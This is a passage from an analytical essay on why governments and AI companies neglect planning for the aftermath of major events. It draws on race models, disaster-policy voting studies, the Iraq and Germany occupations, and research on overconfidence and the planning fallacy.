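| 200 | Winner only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 200 | Both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

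The larger the prize, the less each side prepares. Once the prize reaches twice what full preparation could add, neither side prepares at all, even if both would benefit from it.

Preparation also depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose one has a head start, so that each point it puts into speed counts for four of the other's. With a prize of 80 for the winner alone, the leader puts about 42 points into speed and the follower about 74, and the leader wins about 70 percent of the time. The head start lets the leader prepare more than it would in an even race, while the follower gives up preparation for a better chance of winning. On average, the winner has put 48 points into preparation, compared with 40 when the two are level.

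The model leaves out any benefit of arriving early. If the milestone ends a war or cures a disease, two rivals acting together would still devote some resources to speed. The assumption that preparation uses up what a competitor needs to go fast is more doubtful. Planning costs little, and OpenAI could probably make Dean Ball's small team ten times larger without falling behind. Competitors can't spare time, though, so competition better explains why nobody agrees to wait until preparations are complete than why nobody writes a plan.

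### What the published race models add

The best-known model of this kind, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about safety. Teams of differing ability choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score (ability minus precautions) builds the first AI. The more precautions the winner took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model's equivalent of the size of the prize is "enmity", or how much a team minds another team's success.

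Their formulas easily produce high risks. In one case, two teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, neither knows its own ability or the other's, and skipping precautions could help a team as much as being the most able. Each team then takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams consider losing only half as bad, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. If the original two teams know how able they both are, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, and the risk rises to about 67 percent.

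A disaster in this model is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, so even a reckless team has some reason to be careful. Companies don't have the same incentive to plan for the aftermath, because a company whose systems worked perfectly while millions of people lost their jobs would suffer much less than those people would.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. The threshold can stand for safety research or for how well institutions have prepared. When the leading firm goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is high enough, selfish firms will hold back without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and at low levels they race. An unprepared tax system poses little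 risk to the firms' profits, so by this reasoning it would not slow them down.

The two models lead to different conclusions about openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's ability, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for them.

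In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In his model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. One company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also notes that the Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

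The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted how strongly the companies compete until they raced at that speed. His results therefore show how much the companies would have to care about winning to race that fast, and are not independent evidence that they do. But the gap of more than four years suggests how much time a common rule might give a government to prepare, a benefit Gan does not count.

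Some researchers deny that racing is rational. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and leaves society less time to adapt, so a country acting in its own interest would not race. If this is right, part of the problem is that officials misunderstand their incentives.

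The race explanation fits the early Manhattan Project, whose leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. It fits the project's last months poorly, because the neglect continued after American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. It doesn't fit Iraq at all, because President Bush chose the date of the invasion. Even AI companies can resist competitive pressure. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 despite what its leaders described as a real competitive disadvantage. But it paused for safety, and no company is known to have paused to let governments prepare for a model that worked.

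### "Nothing else matters"

On September 8, 2026, at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in unusually absolute terms that winning the AI race outweighs everything else. Axios quoted him as saying that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". He also said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

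Someone who takes this literally has no reason to spend resources on the aftermath that could be used to move faster, and should also accept a great deal of danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

Bessent's remark covers only one of the two outcomes. His fear has some basis, because a hostile government with far better AI might be able to dictate terms to everybody else, and a plan for payroll taxes would not help much then. But if the United States wins, the Treasury will still have to raise money, and Bessent, as its head, is one of the few people who could order it to prepare.

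He also doesn't seem to have meant it quite literally. Before a summit with China in November, Bessent said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump agreed to the warning system in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. This is roughly what Fudenberg and Koh would predict. Rivals can cooperate against a danger that threatens both, but a warning system for AI incidents doesn't help people who have lost their jobs.

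### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Voters may not reward preparation, which gives elected leaders another reason to neglect it. The best evidence comes from natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes across some 3,000 counties in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and counted what each county had received in the three years before an election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings from one election to the next.

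Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.8 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar was estimated to prevent more than $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

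Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters don't reward preparedness spending. Projects finished within one presidential term did no better with voters than longer ones, which is evidence against the idea that voters overlook projects that outlast the president who began them. Voters also didn't respond more to money spent in the year before the election. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money goes to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would reward it if it did.

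These estimates have limits. Presidents sent more relief to counties that had already supported them, and the researchers accounted for earlier votes but could not rule out every other difference between counties. The $15 is also an average, so if officials pay for the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would prevent less damage.

A more serious challenge is that voters may want preparation. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys of about 2,900 Americans in 2021 and about 2,100 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent said the government should put prevention before relief, and 20 percent said relief should come first. Most still favored prevention after reading arguments for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures, which suggests that respondents weren't just saying what sounded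 responsible. The researchers suspect that voters rarely hear about prevention and that politicians underestimate its popularity.

Both studies can be right. A president who strengthens a levee gets no credit if voters don't hear about it, even if most of them would have approved. Politicians then have little reason to prepare because voters are poorly informed, which is a more hopeful explanation than voter indifference.

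Planning for what follows a war or a new technology is probably even harder to notice than a levee. The electoral explanation fits the Civilian Response Corps well, since Congress never paid for its reserve. It hardly applies to the US Army's early preparations for Germany, because officers don't run for election. AI executives aren't elected either, but they would rely on elected politicians to protect the unemployed.

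### Why an honest plan can be unwelcome

Planning can also threaten the project it is meant to serve. Suppose a government expects a benefit of 120 from reaching a milestone, and the aftermath will cost either 40 or 160, with equal odds. Without a study, the average cost is 100, so the project looks worthwhile, with an expected gain of 20. An honest study would reveal the actual cost. Half the time the government would go ahead and gain 80, and half the time it would cancel and lose nothing, so its expected gain would rise to 40.

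The country should therefore want the study, but a leader who is set on the project and won't personally bear the cost should not want it, because it has an even chance of stopping the project. Such a leader can protect the project without forbidding planning, by starting late, keeping the plan vague or asking only about costs that are easy to accept.

This explanation closely fits the case of Iraq, where the administration refused to say what the war would cost and Pentagon officials treated warnings about the aftermath as arguments against invading. It may also explain why planners prepared more for refugees and food than for security.

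Germany is a useful contrast because the United States was already at war by 1942, and nothing the Army's planners learned about governing Germany could have persuaded Roosevelt to call it off. Planners therefore had less to fear from being honest, and their superiors had less reason to stop them. The exception was the Morgenthau Plan, because publicity about it threatened the war effort, and Roosevelt afterward became wary of detailed plans.

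Iran fits this explanation less well. The Trump administration had an honest forecast from its intelligence agencies and attacked anyway, so it did not need to prevent such a forecast in order to attack.

AI companies may have a similar reason for discretion. If a developer published a serious estimate of how many accountants its next model would replace, the estimate would help finance ministries, but it would also give anyone who wants to regulate the company a figure to cite. No evidence has emerged that a company suppressed such an estimate, but the incentive is strong enough that outsiders shouldn't assume companies that publish no estimates have none.

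### The work that wins promotions

Bureaucratic explanations do not require anyone to gain from a bad aftermath. An army exists to win battles, so it assigns its best people to them and regards what follows as a lesser job. *The Strategic Approach to Operational Planning* (Leonard 2005), written by a naval officer at the Naval War College, quotes an Iraq planner who said the best officers all wanted to work on the combat phase and "the B-team guys were put on Phase IV," the phase after combat. The paper also cites Major Isaiah Wilson, an Army war planner, who faulted American leaders and planners for regarding the occupation as "someone else's mission".

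Leonard also blames the planning manuals. They told officers to identify the enemy's "center of gravity", meaning its main source of strength. In practice, planners chose an armed force, destroyed it and treated that as victory. In Panama in 1989 they chose the Panama Defense Forces, which included the police. American troops quickly broke up these forces, removing the only people who could have kept looters off the streets. The American general in command had one battalion of military police for the whole country, and he later described his task as "to conduct the strike force operation and get out."

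The same habit appeared in the 1991 Gulf War, which otherwise went well. Once the Iraqi army in Kuwait had collapsed, General Norman Schwarzkopf was ready to send his troops home. His chief foreign policy adviser recalled, "We never did have a plan to terminate the war."

Leonard wanted to move the early work of restoring security into the combat phase, so that the officers who planned the fighting would have to plan for that work too. His argument is plausible, but he was a student looking for flaws in the manuals. The manuals are only part of the cause, because Tommy Franks had the authority to put good officers on Phase IV without a new one.

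The US Army is a counterexample. Although it neglected the aftermath in Panama, it had earlier trained officers for Germany well ahead of time because it remembered its troubles after the First World War. An organization's sense of its job can therefore change, but twenty years passed between Colonel Hunt's report on the Rhineland and the first field manual.

### Gaps between offices and walls around them

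Much aftermath work belongs to no single organization. Policing a captured city is partly a job for soldiers, partly for civilian police and partly for whoever pays them, so each can reasonably expect another to start. A former official quoted by Leonard said that if you asked the Pentagon about the aftermath once the fighting was over, people answered, "That's Jerry Bremer's job." This explanation also fits Libya in 2011, where the US and European governments each left the follow-up to the other, and unemployment caused by AI, which no part of the US government clearly has to plan for.

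Yet putting somebody in charge helps mainly if that person wants the job done. Donald Rumsfeld was formally responsible for postwar Iraq but took little interest in it. The Army, by contrast, had been training officers for postwar Germany for a year and a half before Roosevelt settled who would be in charge there.

Secrecy can also keep people who have the facts apart from people who have the authority. Vannevar Bush and James Conant proposed sharing atomic information without knowing that Roosevelt had just rejected the idea. Leonard notes that secrecy rules kept every department except Defense out of the planning for Panama. AI developers keep secrets too, including how capable their unreleased models are, and a labor ministry can hardly prepare for models whose capabilities it doesn't know.

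But the Allied headquarters in London also worked in secret, and it produced three versions of a plan for Germany's collapse in about five months. The leaders who intervened in Libya debated the intervention publicly at the United Nations and still had no plan for what came next. Secrecy does most harm when it excludes the people who would do the planning, and in London it did not exclude them.

### Offices with nothing to show

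A planning office spends most of its time preparing for something that has not happened. When its budget comes up for review, it can show documents and rehearsals, while departments competing for the same money can show tanks or a new AI model. The office looks wasteful if the event never comes, and even if the event comes and goes well, people may conclude that they never needed the office.

After a failure, people support such work for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By the middle of 2008, only 2 percent of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, so the drop is probably smaller than it looks, but concern clearly fell. Support for the State Department's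 stabilization office also faded, but more slowly, over the two decades after the invasion of Iraq.

Planning teams at AI companies have been even shorter-lived. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team before AGI existed, though companies that change quickly also reorganize teams that have produced plenty of results.

The case that doesn't fit is Libya, where the United States still had its stabilization office and hardly used it.

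### Rapport's objection

The political scientist Aaron Rapport identified a common weakness in these explanations in the case of Iraq. *The Long and Short of It* (Rapport, 2012) considers whether officials had too little time and money to spare for the aftermath, whether their organizations were biased, and whether soldiers and civilians got in each other's way. Rapport thought all three explanations were plausible, but none could explain why Bush and Rumsfeld were optimistic about the aftermath but not about the combat.

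An official who is too busy to think about the aftermath would probably have no opinion of it, or an uncertain one, and would not necessarily expect it to be easy. A general who considers the occupation somebody else's job might well expect it to go badly. Franks neglected the phase after the fighting even though he had told Bush it would last years. If leaders were simply trying to sell the war, they could have been as optimistic about the fighting as they were about the aftermath.

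Incentives partly explain why combat got more attention than the aftermath. Generals who worried about combat got more troops, ships and protective suits, and their worries didn't cast doubt on the war because the United States was confident it would eventually beat Saddam's army. Worries about the aftermath raised the question of whether to invade. Leaders therefore had a reason to welcome pessimism about the fighting and discourage it about the occupation.

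That reply explains what officials said in public and which warnings they listened to, but it explains their private beliefs less well. Bush had a lot to lose from a bad occupation, so if he had expected one, self-interest would have led him to prepare for it, even quietly. Rapport thinks people judge distant events differently from near ones, which would have affected leaders even when they had nobody to persuade.

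## Overconfidence and distance in time as explanations

Rapport based his explanation on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the late 1990s. According to the theory, people construe, or picture, distant actions abstractly, by how desirable the goal is, and near ones concretely, by whether they can carry them out. Someone who agrees in January to give a lecture in June thinks about how interesting the subject is, but by late May is thinking about slides and train times.

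In one of Liberman and Trope's experiments, students chose between a difficult assignment on an interesting subject and an easy one on a dull subject. Difficulty mattered more to students who had to do the work soon, and interest mattered more to those who would do it weeks later.

### Why the last step looks easy

In a 2012 article, Rapport argued that people thinking about the last actions in a sequence focus on what they want to achieve and tend to underestimate the costs and risks. The occupation of Iraq came last in the war plan, so Bush and Rumsfeld could have been hard-headed about the invasion and hopeful about the occupation without noticing any contradiction.

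They did divide their attention roughly this way. Tommy Franks briefed Bush on the war plan at least six times between late 2001 and August 2002, and briefed Rumsfeld even more often. Pfiffner, in *Decision Making, Intelligence, and the Iraq War*, found that Bush and his advisers carefully considered the short-term military side of an invasion. But they never explicitly addressed the overall decision to go to war in a formal meeting of the cabinet or the National Security Council.

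The planning documents fit this pattern too. In War and Decision's *Misconception 6*, Douglas Feith recalls that Washington's policy papers were short, while the military's operational plans matched the tail numbers of cargo aircraft with particular containers. This is weaker evidence, because people loading an aircraft need more detail than a cabinet secretary does, whatever they believe about the future.

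Two of Feith's other recollections count against the theory. VPM's excerpt from his memoir, *War and Decision* (2008), describes how Rumsfeld decided, without being asked, to give Bush a list of the calamities a war might bring. His memo of October 2002, which the Pentagon later declassified, has 29 items, including ethnic strife and the possibility that the postwar effort could take eight to ten years instead of two to four. Feith also said, in an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record (2004), that Rumsfeld would have thrown out anyone who tried to tell him what postwar Iraq was going to look like. Feith meant this as a defense, since Rumsfeld could not have been relying on a rosy prediction if he refused to hear any.

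If Feith is right, Rumsfeld was uncertain about the aftermath, not optimistic. But people who are truly uncertain prepare for several outcomes, and the plan for keeping order depended on only one, in which Iraqis did it themselves. Naming a danger also takes less concrete thought than working out who would deal with it, so Rumsfeld could write down "ethnic strife" without choosing the brigade that would have to stop it. This defense of Rapport may be too easy, though, because his theory is hard to refute if it fits both a leader who ignores the risks and one who lists them.

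In *Waging War, Planning Peace*, Rapport (2015) compared Iraq with the occupation of Germany, the planned occupation of North Korea in 1950, and noncombat work in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965. Vietnam may be the most useful comparison because the noncombat work there went on alongside the fighting. If officials judged that work more soberly than a distant occupation, distance in time would be a better explanation than a general lack of interest in such work. James McAllister, author of a book on American policy in postwar Germany, calls Rapport's argument persuasive, though his comment comes from the publisher's own page.

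Four cases are too few to separate the effect of distance in time from the effects of other differences between combat and its aftermath. Generals, for example, had trained for combat throughout their careers and could answer Rumsfeld's questions about it, but few could have answered similar questions about the Iraqi police. The experiments behind the theory also measured ordinary choices, many of them by students, so the claim that presidents think about wars in the same way is an inference. Even the link between abstract thinking and underestimated costs is uncertain, because some experiments have found that people who think about a task abstractly expect it to take longer.

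### The switch from choosing to doing

The political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney offered a different account in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), which tries to explain why governments that fear each other in peacetime are often so confident on the eve of war. They borrowed a model from experimental psychology in which making a decision changes how people think. People weigh their options fairly evenly before they decide, then concentrate on carrying out their choice and become more closed-minded, optimistic and inclined to think they control events.

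Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people become more overconfident when they move from deciding to planning. In 1989 Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney asked some people to plan a project they had already decided on and others to weigh a decision they had not yet made. The planners were more likely to overestimate their influence over a light that came on regardless of what they did.

The two theories make opposite predictions about the months before an invasion. If distance in time causes the optimism, as Rapport argues, leaders should worry more about the aftermath as it gets closer. If making the decision causes it, as Johnson and Tierney argue, leaders should grow more confident once they have decided, however close the aftermath is. Iraq offers a little evidence for each. Bush asked Franks about Phase IV two weeks before the war, which fits Rapport's theory, but he went ahead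 after an answer with little substance, which fits Johnson and Tierney's.

The test is hard to take further because nobody can say when Bush decided. Condoleezza Rice told a colleague in July 2002 that the decision had been made, while Feith describes it as still pending when Rumsfeld drew up his list that autumn. If Rice was right, Rumsfeld was still listing calamities three months after Johnson and Tierney's theory predicts he would have stopped looking for them. The theory also doesn't explain why officials were more confident about the occupation than about the combat.

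### What students expected of their own work

The "planning fallacy" is people's confidence that their own project will go as planned, even though they know most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were close to finishing an honors thesis when they would submit it. On average, those who finished had predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30 percent of the whole group met their best estimate. Fewer than half had finished even by the date they gave on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

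The students do not seem to have been trying to impress anyone, since in a second study, those who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as those who didn't. On average, the students were 74 percent sure of finishing their schoolwork by the time they predicted, but only 37 percent of the projects were done by then. In a third study, students thought aloud while making a prediction. Plans for getting the work done made up 71 percent of their thoughts, and possible problems only 3 percent.

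In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group also described how this assignment could take them as long as usual.

| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error, in days |
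|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering the past did not help much by itself. Students stopped being too optimistic only when they connected their memories with the new task. Even then, their predictions were no more accurate, because they erred about equally in both directions. Obama and Cameron also remembered Iraq without applying all of its lessons to Libya, though this is only an analogy.

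The fourth study also contains a hint about distance in time. Students with a two-week deadline underestimated how long they would take by 1.2 days on average, and those with a one-week deadline by 0.4 days. These errors were about 13 and 9 percent of the time each group took, so most of the difference arose because the longer deadline left more time to be late.

The planning fallacy extends beyond students and individuals. *Backward planning* cites further studies that found it in work-related tasks, and The Psychologist reported an experiment in which people became more optimistic when they made estimates in a group. Some of them focused on how capable their teammates seemed.

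But the planning fallacy alone can't explain why leaders neglect the aftermath in particular. It should also apply to the plan for invading Iraq, yet Rumsfeld questioned that plan closely. Buehler and colleagues also found that people overestimated how long someone else's work would take. Leaders usually expect other people to do most of the work of an aftermath, so by analogy we would expect them to be too pessimistic about it.

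### Confidence and attack

In 2006 Dominic Johnson and other researchers published an experiment on whether confident people start more wars. They recruited 200 volunteers to lead imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds along a border, according to a New Scientist report reposted on Daily Kos. Each player predicted their rank among the 200, then played anonymously against another volunteer for a $10 prize. Players who launched unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves 60th on average, and those who avoided war 75th. The average rank among 200 players is about 100, so even the peaceful players overrated themselves, and the players with the highest expectations tended to get the worst results.

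In a later experiment, Johnson (2012) and his coauthors gave people three imaginary crises, including a counterinsurgency campaign. People who were more confident that their chosen policy would succeed chose more aggressive policies. Political conservatives did too, so confidence was only one of several predictors. Both experiments link confidence with attacking, but neither required players to govern what they had conquered.

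*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, shared biases that are widespread among the public, and were especially prone to false positives, or believing things that were untrue. They resemble a war cabinet much more closely than students do. Still, general overconfidence should affect combat plans and postwar plans alike, so it alone doesn't explain why postwar plans are neglected.

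Overconfidence may persist because it sometimes helps. *Fortune Favours the Bold* argues this with a computer model of war, and Discover's *Overestimating Your Own Abilities May Be an Evolutionary Boost* reports on another model in which overconfidence is an advantage when the prize is large compared with the cost of conflict. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and fighting for it costs 20. Fighting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 20 percent. People who fight only when they think they are stronger miss many fights worth the risk, and overestimating their strength would correct this.

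An expensive aftermath raises the chance of winning needed to justify a fight. If the winner has to spend another 60 to use the prize, winning is worth only 40, and the fight is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 50 percent. The same overconfidence now leads people into fights they should avoid.

### The last war

Gideon Rose puts more weight on how leaders think about war. He told HistoryNet that people concentrate obsessively on the military side of war because they think of it as beating an enemy, not as building a political settlement. He also thinks the lessons of the previous war strongly influence policymakers, whether or not those lessons suit the new one.

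Rose's second point helps explain why governments neglected some aftermaths and not others. Planners in the 1940s had seen the peace of 1919 fail. In Rose's view, the Versailles treaty was too harsh on Germany and left Europe's security problems unsolved, and the Roosevelt administration drew up its postwar policies with that failure in mind. Rumsfeld was thinking of more recent wars when he gave a speech called "Beyond Nation Building" a month before the invasion of Iraq. He criticized the long international missions in the Balkans for making local people dependent on foreigners. A small force that leaves early may avoid that problem, but it could not stop the looting in Baghdad.

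People can draw different lessons from the same war, which is a problem for this explanation. Henry Morgenthau also wanted to avoid repeating the peace of 1919, and concluded that the Allies should treat Germany more harshly. A historian who already knows what a leader did can nearly always find a past war that fits the decision.

### Germany as a test

The early planning for Germany is hard to explain with a theory based on distance in time. When the Army opened its school in Charlottesville in 1942, the occupation was three years away and victory was uncertain, yet officers began to study how to run a town. Rapport's theory could explain this if distance depends on a person's own list of tasks. Occupying Germany was the next job for an instructor at the school, but for Roosevelt it came after winning the war, and in October 1944 he still disliked making detailed plans for it. On this reading,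 putting someone in charge of the aftermath makes it seem closer to that person but not to the president.

The theory fits the content of American policy better than its timing. Morgenthau had a clear goal, to make sure Germany could never attack anyone again, but he had much less to say about how Germans would earn a living without heavy industry. Officials began to doubt such harsh policies once the Army had to run the country. But Germany was unusual because planning started early, and Rose's point about the last war explains that better than the theory does.

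### Sincere optimism, wishful thinking and concealment

Leaders may also sound optimistic because they believe what they want to be true, or because they know better but don't say so. These explanations predict different things about what leaders think in private and how their views change over time.

| Explanation | Private view of the aftermath | As the date approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in time | Hopeful while it is far off | Doubts grow |
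| Switch after a decision | Hopeful once they have decided | Confidence stays high or rises |
| Wishful thinking | Hopeful, like their view of anything else they badly want | Changes only if the evidence becomes hard to ignore |
| Concealment | Worried | Public statements stay hopeful |

Simple wishful thinking doesn't explain Iraq well, because Bush and Rumsfeld must have wanted a quick victory at least as much as an easy occupation, yet they still worried about the fighting. Selective wishful thinking is harder to rule out. People may wish away only the problems they are unwilling to commit the resources to solve, and in Iraq the solution would have required several hundred thousand soldiers.

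The administration did conceal some of its worries, since Rumsfeld kept his list of calamities private. But it also hoped to withdraw most of its troops from Iraq by the fall of 2003. That goal is better evidence of what officials believed than anything they told Congress, and it suggests that much of their optimism was sincere.

According to Buehler and colleagues, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected it to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. An overrun like this doesn't by itself show whether a project's promoters believed their low figures or deliberately quoted them to win approval. The thesis students weren't trying to win anyone's approval and were still too optimistic, so people can make this kind of mistake without deceit, though deceit may well add to it.

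### Developers who expect AGI soon, and developers who are afraid

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on the heads of AI companies, so applying the theories to them requires inference. For a developer who expects AGI within two or three years, the next training run is close and society's adjustment to AGI is the most distant step. Under construal level theory, such a developer would be expected to have specific plans for the model and general hopes for society. OpenAI's documents largely fit this pattern, with specific rules for holding back a dangerous model but only broad hopes for growth and health care. OpenAI's expertise would produce the same pattern, because the company knows how to test a model but has never run a health service.

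Plans should also become more concrete as the date approaches. In 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for an AGI economist and OpenAI introduced Dean Ball's team, which is at least consistent with the theory. Greg Brockman's announcement is a harder test. If he believes AGI is here, its aftermath is no longer distant, and he should be thinking mainly about practical questions. Yet almost three months later, he and Sam Altman proposed limits on superintelligence without specifying the first limit or who would enforce it, possibly because AI developers always have another milestone ahead of them. Someone whose real goal is superintelligence can pass AGI and still think of the aftermath as far away.

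If Johnson and Tierney's theory applies to AI developers, they have become more confident and less willing to stop since deciding years ago to build AGI. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 counts against a strong version of this claim. The models of overconfidence raise another possibility, that a race for a very large prize attracts people who are already unusually confident. Their confidence would then not depend on any particular decision.

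Many people who have worked at AI companies, including Miles Brundage and Ball, have voiced worry. Ordinary overconfidence is a poor explanation for why people who expect trouble would fail to plan for it.

Leaders who fear powerful AI could still be complacent about success. Fear of chemical weapons led the Pentagon to prepare for a dangerous invasion of Iraq in 2003, but its leaders remained hopeful about the occupation. An executive may likewise be terrified of losing control of an AI system but assume that everything will be manageable if that doesn't happen. Fear can also be abstract. A leader who often talks about human extinction but has never worked out who would shut down a data center is neglecting the means of preventing extinction, much as an optimist would.

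Neither overconfidence nor distance in time explains why someone who has thought through the aftermath in detail and expects it to go badly still does not prepare. Competition and the other incentives are a better explanation in that case.

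## Whether war is a fair comparison and whether planning can wait

Most of the evidence that leaders neglect aftermaths comes from wars. The arrival of powerful AI differs from an invasion in ways that affect how much planning it requires and how early that planning has to start. The best reason for leaving much of the work until later is that AI might help to plan for its own aftermath.

### How AI differs from a war

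Baghdad fell on a particular date, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI will not arrive on one. They specifically reject the comparison with the atomic bomb, which had clearly gone off and helped end the Second World War quickly. They think AI has no such threshold and that its economic effects will take decades, because companies first have to develop products, train staff and reorganize their work.

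If the change is gradual, governments will have time to notice and correct mistakes, which the planners for Baghdad did not have. But no single event will force anyone to start planning. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) considers the term AGI too vague, and advises people who predict a sudden change to name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research. Planners who postpone a question could also name a milestone, so that everyone knows when to return to it.

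AI also leaves governments in place. Iraq's police went home and looters burned its ministries, whereas the tax office will open as usual the morning after a company announces AGI. Governments would also be planning for their own countries, which they understand far better than American officials understood Iraq, so much less stabilization should be needed. But nobody will be able to rule by decree, as an occupying general can. A plan for jobs and taxes will have to pass the legislature in every country that wants one, which is a reason to start earlier.

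Governments get less warning of powerful AI than of a war they plan themselves, and they have more parties to coordinate. A president who plans an invasion controls the date and the army, but no head of government decides when OpenAI, Google and their Chinese competitors finish their next models. Having several developers may help, though. Narayanan and Kapoor expect knowledge of how to build AI to spread between countries so quickly that nobody keeps a lasting lead. If they are right, winning the race would bring less advantage than the competitors assume, and competitors who realized this could put more effort into preparing.

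Some mistakes with AI may be harder to reverse than mistakes made after a war. The United States replaced its harsh directive for Germany after two years, but a small group that used AI to take over a country could stop anyone from removing it from power. This is a reason to plan early against the worst mistakes, but also to be careful with early plans, since a bad rule could become just as permanent.

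Finally, AI systems already help people write plans of all kinds, which an atomic bomb could not do. No government in the historical cases could expect to gain a better planner by reaching its milestone, so those cases can't show whether it is wise to wait for one.

### Starting conditions and effort

Even in war, it is uncertain how much a plan can achieve. David Hendrickson and Robert Tucker argued that no plan could have rescued the occupation of Iraq, and statistics from other countries give them some support. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which a foreign government removed a country's leader. They found that reforms such as sponsoring elections had little success in producing a democracy unless the country was already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in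 representative government.

Interveners choose their targets, so a simple count of successes would be misleading. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a policy brief by Downes and Monten, therefore compares each target country with similar ones that kept their leaders. It reports that intervention brought little democratic gain on average. Democracies that intervened did no better than dictatorships, and the United States did no better than other democracies. West Germany and Japan succeeded partly because they already had industrial economies and little ethnic division. The brief also notes that poor, weak states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterward.

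The evidence against institution-building is weaker than this summary suggests. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, points out that efforts to build institutions are associated with democracy in the study's simpler tests. When the researchers compare only similar countries, the link weakens to a level that chance alone could produce about one time in ten. Peceny agrees that those comparisons deserve more weight, but he notes that the study counts only cases in which foreigners removed a leader, so it omits peace settlements such as the one that ended the war in Bosnia. Adding these might make institution-building look more effective, although adding failed attempts to overthrow governments might cancel the gain.

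James Dobbins, a former American diplomat at RAND, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003). He compared seven American operations and judged that the successes differed from the failures mainly in the level of effort. The United States and its allies had put 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops per inhabitant into Kosovo as into Afghanistan. Seven cases can't settle the matter, though, and Japan fits the pattern badly, since it became a stable democracy with about as much aid per person as Afghanistan received and less than Haiti did.

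The two sides are partly measuring different things. Dobbins, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Obstacles to Peace*, studied twenty operations since the Cold War whose main purpose was to keep war from returning. Almost all of the countries improved, though those that started with better institutions and economies ended up better off. Corruption never fell by much in the six countries they examined most closely. Many of these operations had the consent of the parties that had been fighting. RAND (2007) estimated that suppressing an active conflict takes ten times as much money and manpower as an operation that starts with such consent. So outsiders who put in enough effort can often secure peace where the local parties want it, but they can seldom create a democracy where conditions are poor.

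These studies counted troops, aid and elections but did not measure planning, so an expensive, badly planned operation would still score high on effort.

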